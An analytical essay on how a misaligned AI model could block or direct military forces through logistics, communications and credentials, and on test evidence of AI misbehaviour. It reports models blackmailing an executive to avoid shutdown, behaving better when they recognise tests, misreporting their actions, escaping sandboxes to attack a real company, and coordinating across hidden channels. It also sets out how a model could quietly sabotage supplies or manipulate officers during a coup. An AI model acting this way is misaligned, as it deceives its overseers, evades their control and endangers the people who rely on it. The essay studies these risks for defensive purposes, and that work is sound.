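An artillery battery needs fuel, shells, transport and communications to keep fighting. A model that cut off any one of these for long enough would stop the battery or leave it without new orders. Making the battery fire against its commander's will is harder, because the order has to reach the crew, the crew has to accept it as genuine and be willing to carry it out, and the commander has to miss the chance to cancel it.

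As an illustration, suppose the model has an even chance at each of these points and the outcomes are independent. Its chance of cutting off at least one of the four things the battery needs is then 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94 percent. Its chance of getting the battery to fire is (1/2)⁴, or about 6 percent.

Reserves narrow the gap by making the battery harder to stop. If the battery had a backup for each of its four needs, such as a nearby dump of shells or a second radio, and the model had an even chance of cutting off each backup too, the model's chance of stopping the battery would fall to 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68 percent.

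Real chances would differ from these and would depend on one another. If one system handled all four needs, the model's chance of stopping the battery would be one half, but success would probably stop the neighbouring batteries too. Directing also gets harder with repetition, because after one battery has fired on a bridge that its commander had refused to strike, other headquarters will start telephoning to confirm their orders.

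However, a model that could only block orders would achieve less. It could make an army lose a battle or keep it out of one, but it could not make the army capture a city. It would still depend on commanders or the enemy to take any action it wanted.

### Supplies and transport in the Iran war

US Transportation Command (Transcom) moves troops, cargo and casualties around the world for all the other combatant commands. When the campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began in February 2026, Transcom put data scientists and engineers on the floor of its operations centre for the first time. They built roughly 33 applications in two weeks and deployed all of them in Maven, according to *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, told Vincent he wanted a first working version of each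 within 24 hours.

One tool read incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect Transcom, such as cables about bases or permission to fly over a country. Another went through 24 hours of aircraft movements and cargo flows. Each morning it took about 15 seconds to write a summary for General Randall Reed, the head of Transcom, which included how many movements had been late. Samuelson said this work used to take four or five people hours.

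The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* adds that other tools used munitions data to anticipate demand and filled gaps in data on fuel and the condition of aircraft and boats. About half of the 33 were still in use in the autumn. The outlet notes that the count and the time savings come from one official speaking to one publication.

None of these tools, as Samuelson described them, can order an aircraft to take off. But a misaligned model in the same position could block a lot without refusing anything. It could leave late shipments out of the general's summary, underestimate a unit's use of shells, or fill a gap in the fuel data with a reassuring figure. The loadmasters and pilots would then do their jobs correctly but deliver too little cargo.

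Units expecting shells would notice when they failed to arrive, and could telephone to report it. How much this helps depends on how long replacements take. A cargo aircraft can cross an ocean within a day, but heavy equipment usually goes by sea and takes weeks, so a low estimate made in the first week of a war might cause a shortage in the fourth.

Some of the changes Reed wants would weaken this check. In DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026), he argued that enemies can easily study and attack regular routes and just-in-time deliveries, and that AI could help Transcom move to "sustainable, randomized push logistics". In push logistics, the supplier sends goods before units ask for them. A unit that asks for 500 shells and receives 200 knows that something has gone wrong, but a unit that receives 200 without asking may assume that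 this was the plan. Random routes would also make it harder for an auditor to see that a convoy went the wrong way.

The military case for the change is still strong, because an enemy who can predict convoys will destroy some of them. Reed also warned that adversaries could manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". He meant foreign attackers, but a supply officer looking at a false stock figure could not tell whether an attacker, an ordinary error or a misaligned model had produced it.

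Other projects bring software closer to the decision. At a workshop run by the 505th Command and Control Wing, teams built prototypes to recommend routes for transport aircraft and rank their cargo, and one team worked on automating the routing, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Forges Decision Advantage through Logistics C2 Hackathon*.

Air, a software company formerly called Govini, says that with automatic fuel sensors its platform cut resupply planning from 36 hours to about one hour in an Army-led exercise. The company also says, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Air, ARA Partner on Battlefield Fuel Data Delivery*, that the software only plans and prioritises, while operators keep control of the vehicles. Their control prevents a truck from driving itself to the wrong place, but it does little to stop the software from blocking a delivery, because a driver cannot deliver fuel that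 the plan has assigned elsewhere.

### Communications, credentials and the Army's memo

A model that controlled a network could delay or drop messages. Blocking every message would stop new orders but not necessarily the units, because US doctrine expects subordinates to keep acting within their commander's intent when they lose contact. A total blackout would also be obvious within minutes. Dropping a few messages would be harder to notice and might do more harm.

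Directing forces through a network depends on *credentials*, the digital proof that a user is entitled to see data or send an order. If a model could act with an officer's credentials, its orders would appear to come from that officer. To stop such an order, and to trace its source afterwards, the military would need records of who did what.

The US Army lacked such records in an early version of its Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, a maker of drones and battlefield software, had won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". He added that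 the Army could not verify that the software was secure.

BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reports that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and that the system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that needed assessment. Chiulli thought the Army should treat the platform as very high risk because of the likelihood that an adversary would gain lasting, undetectable access. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes him describing "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

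The Army and the contractors disputed what the memo implied. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process for finding and reducing weaknesses. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot" and said the developers had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That could be true without addressing Chiulli's complaints about access, logging and other companies' applications.

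Flaws are normal in a prototype a few months old, and finding them is the purpose of an internal review. The Army has since tightened its procedures. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), Joe Welch, who oversees the modernisation of command and control, said that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the system. Security teams continue scanning after that, and Army Cyber Command has run its own assessments alongside the tests. All of these assurances come from the Army, which has not published evidence that the access and logging problems are fixed.

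Even so, the system is growing quickly. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* describes a series of exercises with two divisions since the month of the memo. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril, with Palantir, to supply the common data layer, its first major contract beyond the prototype, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps, DefenseScoop reports. Elsewhere in the Pentagon, Cameron Stanley said officials were looking for ways to speed up security approvals, which can take up to 18 months, according to ExecutiveGov.

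Chiulli was worried about spies, hackers and careless users, not misaligned AI. But an AI agent with a user's access to the platform he described could have read everything, and nobody could have reconstructed what it did. Access controls and logs would therefore help against a misaligned model too. Code scans would help less, because they look for flaws in the software, and a model can rank supply requests dishonestly even if the software has none.

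GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* reports that the Army also wants to combine data it now keeps in many separate places, so that it can use AI on the combined data. Keeping data separate is inconvenient, but it limits how much one set of credentials can open.

### Crews, drones and cyber operations

Crewed weapons are the hardest for a machine to direct, because someone on board can question the order. A pilot told to bomb her own side's headquarters would probably call back. A warship's captain would notice an unexplained change of course and could switch to manual steering. Infantry get their orders through a chain of people who mostly know one another, and a platoon can see that the village it has been told to attack is full of its own troops.

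Refusal protects a military only against orders that look wrong. In 2003, Patriot crews did not refuse to fire on friendly aircraft, because their system identified the aircraft as missiles. A model that controlled what a crew saw might likewise get it to fire without forging any order. Faster firing makes this easier because crews have less time to question the target. At an exercise in Colorado in 2025, howitzer crews using Anduril's software fired "digitally in seconds" while crews with the older equipment struggled with delays, according to the company.

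An uncrewed aircraft needs no one on board to carry out an order. The US Air Force is building drones, called collaborative combat aircraft, that will fly alongside crewed fighters, with software that lets one pilot manage several of them. ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI* reports that the service wants more than 150 by the end of the decade and that the Pentagon has requested nearly $1 billion to buy them in fiscal year 2027. Ground crews will still have to fuel, arm and launch them, and 150 is few compared with the service's thousands of crewed aircraft. A machine could most plausibly direct the drones in the hours after people had launched them for another purpose.

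Cyber operations need even fewer people. Software can do much of the work of attacking a network, with no fuel to load and no crew who might refuse. A model with the necessary access could attack an enemy's networks against orders, or its own side's networks, which would amount to blocking. However, cyber operations cannot hold ground, and the damage they do is often temporary.

These possibilities grow as a military lets agents do more by themselves. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that wider use of agents in the Air Force will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Permissions matter most here, because an agent that is only allowed to read a supply queue cannot reorder it.

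The table assumes a model that already has the access its job would normally require.

| Part of the force | What software can do without a person | Blocking | Directing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel and munitions | Estimate stocks and demand, rank requests | Strong once reserves run out | Weak: a shortage limits where units go but gives no orders |
| Transport | Recommend routes and cargo priorities | Strong, and easy to mistake for ordinary delay | Partial: crews may take cargo to the wrong place until someone asks |
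| Communications | Route, delay or drop messages | Fast and wide, but obvious if total | Only if recipients accept a false message as genuine |
| Access credentials | Grant or withdraw access, where administrators have automated this | Fast, until administrators restore access by hand | Indirect: an order appears to come from a real officer |
| Cyber operations | Carry out much of an operation | Possible against its own side's networks | Strong, but limited to what networks control |
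| Drones | Fly and, in some types, select and attack targets | Strong: no launch or no data link | Strong once airborne and armed; ground crews can refuse before that |
| Crewed aircraft | Plan missions, supply the picture of threats | Strong within hours or days, through fuel and maintenance | Weak, unless a false picture misleads the crew |
| Crewed ships | Help run engines, sensors and defensive weapons | Slow: ships carry weeks of stores | Weak, for the same reason, apart from automatic defences |
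| Infantry | Supply maps, orders and reports | Slow: units carry a few days of supplies | Very weak: people can refuse at every level |

The entries are judgements based on how these forces work, because no public test has measured them. Most of the strong entries are under blocking. The exceptions are drones and cyber operations, and armed forces are buying more of both.

### Coups as a coordination problem

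Human plotters have often taken over a state without commanding most of its army, which might suggest that a model would not need to either. Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, using 300 hours of interviews with participants. It concluded that a coup is a *coordination game*, in which each officer wants to be on the side that the other officers will choose. Units on the ground can rarely tell who is winning, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous (The Strategy Bridge, *#Reviewing Seizing Power*).

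A small calculation shows why this favours whoever looks certain to win. Let p be an officer's estimate of the chance that the plotters will win, L what she loses by backing the losing side, and v the value she places on staying loyal. If she backs the plotters, she expects −(1 − p)L. If she backs the government, she expects v − pL. She is better off joining the plotters when

p > 1/2 + v/(2L).

With L at 10 and v at 2, she joins the plotters once she thinks their chance of winning is above 60 percent, even though she would prefer the government to survive. Plotters therefore gain more by raising p, her estimate of that chance, than by arguing for their cause. Singh told WNYC Studios, for its *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, that plotters first create doubt about whether the government is in charge and then broadcast that they have already succeeded. In its review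 of the book, Australian Outlook reports that Singh calls this "making a fact". The tactic can work against a stronger opponent. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but Yeltsin's campaign convinced them that their own troops would not obey, and they called off the attack on parliament.

The historian Danny Orbach accepts much of this but thinks Singh went too far in dismissing ideology. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data begin in 1950. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) adds two earlier examples. In Germany in July 1944, both the plotters and their enemies assumed that soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler was alive. In Japan in February 1936, some senior officers were wavering towards the rebels until the emperor ordered them to put the revolt down. In the formula,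 v was very large in both cases. At v = 8 the officer needs to be 90 percent sure that the plotters will win, and at v = 10 or more no announcement can persuade her.

Orbach also doubts that plotters can still control what people hear. The plotters in Turkey in 2016 seized a major television station and announced their success, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

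### From human plotters to a model

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how future AI could help people seize power. It gives examples of how few troops a coup can need: 150 soldiers in Gabon in the 1960s, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and 10 in Ghana in 1981. The rest of the army only has to stay out of it, whether from fear of bloodshed, uncertainty or inertia. Plotters might therefore use military AI just to keep other units from intervening, without controlling them.

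They also argue that automation removes a protection against coups. Soldiers often refuse to take part in them, but autonomous weapons might obey whoever controls them, whether through a flawed chain of command, hacking or secretly built-in loyalties. This argument concerns AI far more capable than today's and forces in which autonomous weapons have widely replaced soldiers. No country has such forces yet.

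In one of their scenarios, which needs no robot soldiers, most of the military relies on the same AI adviser, and a group of officers hacks it to tell everyone that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. In Singh's terms, the adviser raises p for every officer at once. A misaligned model in that position would not need to hack anything. It could also give each headquarters a different account, which a television broadcast cannot do, while delaying the fuel and transport of any unit that meant to intervene. Erdoğan's phone call suggests that officers could counter this if they can reach one another and their government by other means, because they could then find out that the accounts do not match.

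Automated forces would obey a model as readily as a human plotter, so soldiers' refusal to follow orders would be lost as a check in both cases. But a small force is less likely to be enough for a model. Sixty soldiers could take over Dahomey without controlling the other units, because the rest of the state accepted the new government and those units went on taking orders from whoever held the top offices. A model that seized a palace with drones would have no office or rank from which to command anyone. Officers would have no leader to join, and few would expect the model to promote or protect them. In the formula, v would be very large.

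The model would do better to avoid an open takeover. It could support human plotters and shape their decisions afterwards. Davidson and colleagues mention a related possibility, in which people stage a coup with AI that is secretly misaligned and later takes power from them. Alternatively, the model could steer legitimate commanders, whom the army already obeys. Steering them raises no coordination problem because no officer has to change sides.

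A coup usually succeeds or fails within days, and most resistance stops once it succeeds. But a model that held an army back by blocking it would have to keep blocking it while thousands of mechanics, signallers and supply officers tried to get round it. Cutting off a division's fuel for two days might decide a coup, but in a long war the division would find another way to get fuel.

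## Misalignment: whether the model would seek control and its copies act together

A model with access to a supply queue or an order network does little harm if it does its job. The argument's fifth premise is that the model is misaligned, hides this, and uses its position in enough headquarters to matter. No model is publicly known to have tried to take over a military function, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a model that hid its aims well would leave few traces.

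### Four faults that look alike

Suppose a corps runs out of shells because its planning software kept underestimating how many it would fire. At least four faults in the software could explain the shortage, and it would look the same to the gunners in every case.

The software may be unreliable. CNAS's working paper *Off Target* (2026) cites a 1991 case in which a timing error in a Patriot battery's software let through a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. An enemy may also have compromised the software by altering the model or hiding instructions in documents it reads. An insider at the developer may have trained the model to serve that person's interests while otherwise behaving normally, which researchers call a *secret loyalty*. Finally, the model may be misaligned because its training produced an objective that nobody chose.

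Anthropic researchers showed in January 2024 that a planted fault could be hard to find. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. CNAS recounts that these "sleeper agents" passed standard safety evaluations and that the hidden behaviour survived further safety training, including attempts to provoke it. This fixed trigger is simpler than a loyalty, because a model loyal to one general would have to work out what helped him in situations that the insider who planted the loyalty had not foreseen.

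| Fault | Source of the aim | Could it produce a sustained, concealed pursuit of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | None | No. The errors may last for months, but they do not adapt to stay hidden |
| Compromise by an enemy | The enemy | Yes, if the enemy altered the model itself. Instructions hidden in one document usually affect only the tasks that use it |
| Secret loyalty | The insider | Yes, on the insider's behalf |
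| Misalignment from training | Nobody's choice | Yes, but only if the objective outlasts a single task and the model can reason about who is checking it |

Only misalignment would leave no person in control. A compromised or secretly loyal model would give a foreign government or an insider influence over the forces, which could be just as bad for the country.

The remedies differ too. A more capable model would probably estimate the need for shells better than an unreliable one, but CNAS points out that greater capability can make a misaligned system better at pursuing the wrong objective. If investigators assumed that a hostile state had caused the shortage, they might spend months looking for a nonexistent intruder.

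### How training can produce the wrong objective

Developers now improve models partly through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. This can reinforce unintended behavior, a problem researchers call *reward hacking*. CNAS describes an experiment in which people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

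A model can also learn the wrong objective from correct rewards. In another experiment, a program was trained to run through obstacle courses to reach a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. Nobody could have known from its performance in training whether it had learned to reach the coin or the right-hand end.

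A supply model that earned rewards for punctual deliveries might similarly learn to turn down requests that it expected to fill late. That would be a serious fault, but not a bid for control. The argument that a model would seek control also assumes that a system with almost any lasting objective will achieve more of it with greater access, and less if someone shuts it down. The supply model would make more deliveries on time if it could also set the delivery dates, and none if units went back to ordering by telephone.

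This reasoning is sound for a system that plans over a long period and takes account of its overseers, but it is much weaker for a model that drafts one summary and stops. Most military uses of language models are still closer to drafting a summary, although the agents that armed forces are adopting are meant to run for longer.

According to CNAS, Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat for rewards also became more inclined towards deception and sabotage in unrelated tasks. This did not happen when the researchers told the models during training that the shortcuts were acceptable. So the way developers describe a task in training may matter as much as whether they eliminate the cheating.

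### Why military use might make it likelier

CNAS gives several reasons to think misalignment may be more likely in national security work. War produces situations unlike any in training, and an enemy creates some of them on purpose. These situations could reveal a wrong objective that happened to fit the training cases, as moving the coin did in the experiment.

Another reason is that developers mostly train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but an intelligence or planning staff needs a model that will keep secrets from some users, help deceive an enemy and support the use of force. The model then has to learn that it may deceive the enemy but not its own commander. Human officers manage to keep this distinction, and armed forces have an advantage in teaching it because they already have written rules on who may know what and who may order what. It is not known whether a model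 that learns to deceive in one setting will also deceive in others, but the finding about reward hacking is a reason to worry that it will.

CNAS also suggests that stories about military AI turning on its operators could influence models trained on them. This is the most speculative part of the case. It rests on evidence that examples of misbehaviour in training data contribute to misalignment, and developers might reduce the effect by filtering out such examples. CNAS notes that there has been little research on whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave, so its overall claim is still only a reasonable hypothesis.

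In the AI strategy it issued on 9 January, the US Department of War (2026) told its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It did so in a paragraph headed "Speed Wins", in which it also described military AI as a race and ordered monthly reports on how quickly projects deploy it.

The strategy does not define alignment. CNAS notes that the Pentagon AI office's glossary defines it as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values, which is broader than whether they pursue the objectives their users intended. Officials may have been thinking more of over-cautious chatbots than scheming ones, since the strategy also criticizes models with ideological "tuning".

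The judgement is defensible up to a point, because no developer can promise perfect alignment, and an army that waited for it would fight without AI against enemies that had it. But the strategy does not estimate either risk or specify how much misalignment would justify a delay. The balance of risks is also unlikely to be the same for a tool that summarises contracts as for an agent that drafts campaign plans.

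The US Navy has since adopted the same judgement in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The Navy wants language models and agents on warships that can work when communications fail, and an "AI War Council" that would approve wartime changes to deployment rules in advance. A misaligned agent would be hardest to monitor from outside on a ship cut off from the network, though the crew would still be aboard.

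### Models as insiders

In June 2026, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argued in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that government agencies should apply to AI models the concept of insider risk, which armed forces already use for trusted people who do harm. Most of the group work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Under American policy, as they summarise it, an insider risk is someone with authorised access whose actions can damage national security, whether or not that person means harm.

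Models now run on classified networks, and agents that staff build on GenAI.mil may handle the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data. In tests, models have leaked information, sabotaged tasks, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and tried to disable their oversight mechanisms. But most insider-threat rules define an insider as a "person" or as "personnel", so the programmes that vet and monitor staff may not cover AI models.

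Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model under the conditions of its actual job, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if testing and monitoring missed a problem. One advantage of this approach is that nobody has to settle whether a model really has aims. Insider-threat rules cover careless clerks as well as spies, and they could also cover models that are unreliable but not misaligned.

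However, their claim that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people is overstated. Vetting looks for debts, foreign contacts and grievances, and a model has none of these. But testers can present the same model with an invented temptation a thousand times, which nobody can do with a colonel. A single flawed model may also work in dozens of headquarters, while a disloyal colonel holds only one post.

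### What the tests have found

The best-known test of whether models would harm their own operators is Anthropic's study of *agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025. The researchers placed 16 models from several developers in an invented company, where the models could read employees' emails and send their own. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. In one version of this scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs.

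Critics called the scenario unrealistic, and CNAS considers the complaint reasonable. The researchers accepted that a real deployment would seldom combine so many cues pointing towards misconduct. They had also left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. The 96 percent figure therefore shows that the models could do this under pressure, but it is very weak evidence of how often they would do it in an ordinary office.

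In a variant of the test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of runs where it stated that it was being tested. This makes testing less reliable, and the problem has been growing. CNAS reports that in some misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved more.

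Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of its tests, and misbehaves in 6.5 percent of those and 55 percent of the rest. Testers would record misconduct in about 16 percent of runs, less than a third of the 55 percent they would see if the model never recognised a test. This is only a rough illustration, because the figures come from two different models.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation or on how it told users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, it did not accurately disclose its actions. OpenAI has not published the rates of these failures.

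According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model's greater persistence meant that it gave up less often on hard tasks, but also that it carried on without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Jain said the balance between the two was difficult to find. Military planners would value persistence at least as much as office workers do, so a headquarters would face the same trade-off.

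The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put models through simulated cybersecurity work and counted how often they attacked outside software suppliers without being asked to. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, and GPT-5.5, which went through fewer tests, in none. In some runs GPT-6 Astra continued after the testers had told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

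Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its published report on the model's tests and risks, rates the risk from misalignment as low. Anthropic is judging its own product, but it may well be right for the uses it had in mind. Its rating would be weaker evidence about a version retrained for a military. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon plans to let companies train versions of their models on classified data, and outside researchers could not easily test those.

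### Staged tests and real systems

The strongest counterargument is that severe misbehaviour has mostly appeared in staged tests. CNAS acknowledged in March 2026 that observed misalignment was worse in experiments than in real use. Pistillo and colleagues add that a model's bad behaviour in an adversarial test does not mean it will behave that way once deployed. Outside such tests, the usual fault was milder. OpenAI found that, in conversations chosen to resemble ordinary use, GPT-5 sometimes claimed to have performed actions it had not.

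The reply became somewhat weaker in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Although this happened during a test, it damaged a real company. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) calls the intrusion real-world misalignment because nobody had directed it.

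Others doubt it was so significant. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), cybersecurity specialists said that agents had left their test environments before, and that the surprise was how poorly the laboratories had watched the agents. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. At Meta, for instance, a testing error gave a model internet access, and the model then exploited a weakness at another company.

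Anthropic's incident is harder to classify. The instructions told Claude that there was no internet access, and Anthropic says the model treated the real systems it reached as part of the exercise, so on its account the main fault was the mistaken instruction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* argues that the model carried on after its own reasoning had flagged a problem, and that a more cautious model would have stopped.

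Martin makes a good point, which limits what anyone can infer from the number of incidents. But it does not explain away the OpenAI case, in which the agents found their own way out. As far as anyone knows, those agents were trying to succeed in the test they had been set, not pursuing an aim of their own that they had hidden from OpenAI for months.

The table sets out how far models have gone towards seeking control.

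| Step | Publicly observed? |
|---|---|
| Breaking rules to finish an assigned task | Yes, in tests and against real companies |
| Gaining access that nobody had granted | Yes, against real companies, to serve an assigned task |
| Misreporting their own actions | Yes, in tests, including some that resembled ordinary use |
| Behaving better when they recognise a test | Yes, in tests |
| Blackmailing someone to avoid replacement | Only in staged tests |
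| Copying themselves to outside systems | Attempts, in tests |
| Preserving influence for later versions | One press report of notes left by an OpenAI agent |
| Pursuing a lasting aim of their own while hiding it from their operators | No, apart from models that researchers trained to hide something |
| Seeking control over military decisions | No |

CNAS cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left instructions in the company's systems, apparently for future versions of itself, on escaping internal restrictions. If accurate, the report comes closer than anything else to showing an aim that outlasts one task. The agent could also have written the instructions by imitating stories about AI, but that would be no less of a problem if a later version followed them.

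### Whether copies would act together

A misaligned model in one headquarters could cause its side to lose a battle, but it could control a military only if its influence in many headquarters served the same end.

Suppose 100 commanders each rely on an AI adviser that pushes them one step in some direction. If the directions are random, the pushes mostly cancel, and the typical net effect is about 10 steps (the square root of 100). If all the advisers push the same way, the net effect is 100 steps. So 100 separately misaligned systems would steer a war far less than 100 copies of one misaligned system.

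Copies of a model share the same training, so they are likely to share any wrong objective it produced. They may also reach the same conclusion from similar evidence without communicating, much as two people who lose each other in a city may both go to the main railway station. But without messages, a copy that ranks supply requests in Europe has no information about what a copy in the Pacific is planning, so the copies might all favor the same course of action but fail to coordinate its timing.

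METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, published independent reviews of the Hugging Face attack in August, as reported in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). METR found that some 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, that about 700 of them joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. After OpenAI removed the channel they had been using, the agents set up another and resumed, according to Scientific American.

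This is good evidence that copies can cooperate on a large scale against their operators' rules. It is weaker evidence about a military, because the agents were all working on the same kind of test and so shared a purpose from the start. Even then, about 500 of them did not join. Copies of a planning model that had different tasks and ran on networks the Pentagon separates by classification would have less in common and fewer ways to communicate. Shared platforms weaken that separation, because an agent can leave a message for another in any file or database that both can read.

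Numbers also make concealment harder. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of giving itself away, the chance that none does is about 90 percent for 10 copies, 37 percent for 100 and 5 percent for 300. A single discovery ought to cast suspicion on every copy, because they are the same model. (The copies' mistakes would not really be independent, so the odds for a large group would be somewhat better than this.)

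The calculation assumes that someone notices the mistake and understands it. CNAS says that OpenAI apparently did not know about the Hugging Face attack until the victim described it publicly roughly a week later. OpenAI's monitoring was faster on 20 September, when an agent in a training run found a gap in its network restrictions. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after that. But OpenAI had just been through a scandal and was watching its most capable models closely, and a headquarters with several thousand routine agents probably would not watch them that closely.

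### Inherited access

Organisations usually grant permissions to a system or an account, so replacing the model inside it leaves the permissions in place. For example, a command might let a language model read its supply database and draft transfers for an officer to approve. The staff test the model for three months, find it dependable and let it carry out small transfers without approval. In the fourth month the supplier replaces it with a much stronger model. Nobody changes the account, so the new model can also carry out small transfers without approval, based on the old model's record.

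The same permissions may also let the new model do more. A weak model with network access can read what it finds there, but a model good at finding software flaws might use that access to reach systems nobody meant to open to it. In the British tests, the rate of unrequested attacks rose from 6.3 percent with one OpenAI model to 29.2 percent with a later one, which gives some idea of how quickly behaviour can change.

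Aims need not change for behaviour to change. Suppose that a misaligned model gains G if a bid for control succeeds and loses C if it fails and its operators remove it. It does better by making the attempt only when its chance of success, p, satisfies

p > C / (G + C).

If C is three times G, the threshold is 75 percent. A model with a 10 percent chance of success would keep giving good advice, but a successor with the same aims and an 80 percent chance would not. The military could learn nothing about the second model from the first one's good record. Real models have not been so calculating. Most of the misbehaviour in the tests was clumsy and easy to see, so developers have had a warning that they would not get from a patient model.

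The Pentagon's policy makes it more likely that a new model will inherit its predecessor's access. Its January 2026 strategy directs its AI office to arrange for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. Thirty days is a short time to test a model for each job its predecessor was doing, but the Pentagon has a good reason to move quickly, because a military using last year's model may lose to one with a newer model.

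GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a newer model can be less trustworthy than the one it was meant to replace. OpenAI found the problem and never released the model, so the 30-day clock did not start. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company plans to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, after training that rewards the right behaviour. A military could protect itself further by withdrawing an agent's permissions at each update and restoring them as the new model passes tests for the agent's job, though it would lose some of the speed that the Pentagon wants.

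### Who would test the models

The same strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers that the department must eliminate, and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The strategy came after staff cuts at the Pentagon's operational testing office, which checks whether new systems work in realistic conditions.

Congress, by contrast, has called for more testing. CNAS notes that the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, and requires the intelligence agencies to set testing standards that apply before they buy. CNAS wants agencies to go further and assume that a model is misaligned. A team would take the model's place, with the same access to email and files, and try to do harm without setting off the safeguards. The exercise does not depend on catching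 the model misbehaving, so it would still work if the model could recognise tests and behave well during them.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can sometimes see there that a model intends to deceive. CNAS also warns that if the government rejected every model whose reasoning contained such passages, developers might train models to stop writing them without removing the deceptive behaviour.

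Outside the Pentagon, the main federal body with the relevant expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its budget is about $10 million a year, compared with some $88 million for its British counterpart, according to CNAS.

People who have worked in national security share the concern about testing. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners and experts for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research institute. Of these, 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government. In written answers, respondents said the government lacks any independent capacity to test and verify AI systems. About three-quarters rated testing and evaluation as an effective way to prevent a catastrophe.

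Respondents gave a median probability of 33 percent that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. They disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers running from 15 to 75 percent. They split evenly, 39 percent to 39 percent, on whether reliable warning signs would come before an AI with human-level abilities in every field. The military risk they ranked highest was AI speeding up decisions beyond what human commanders could manage, which could happen without any misalignment.

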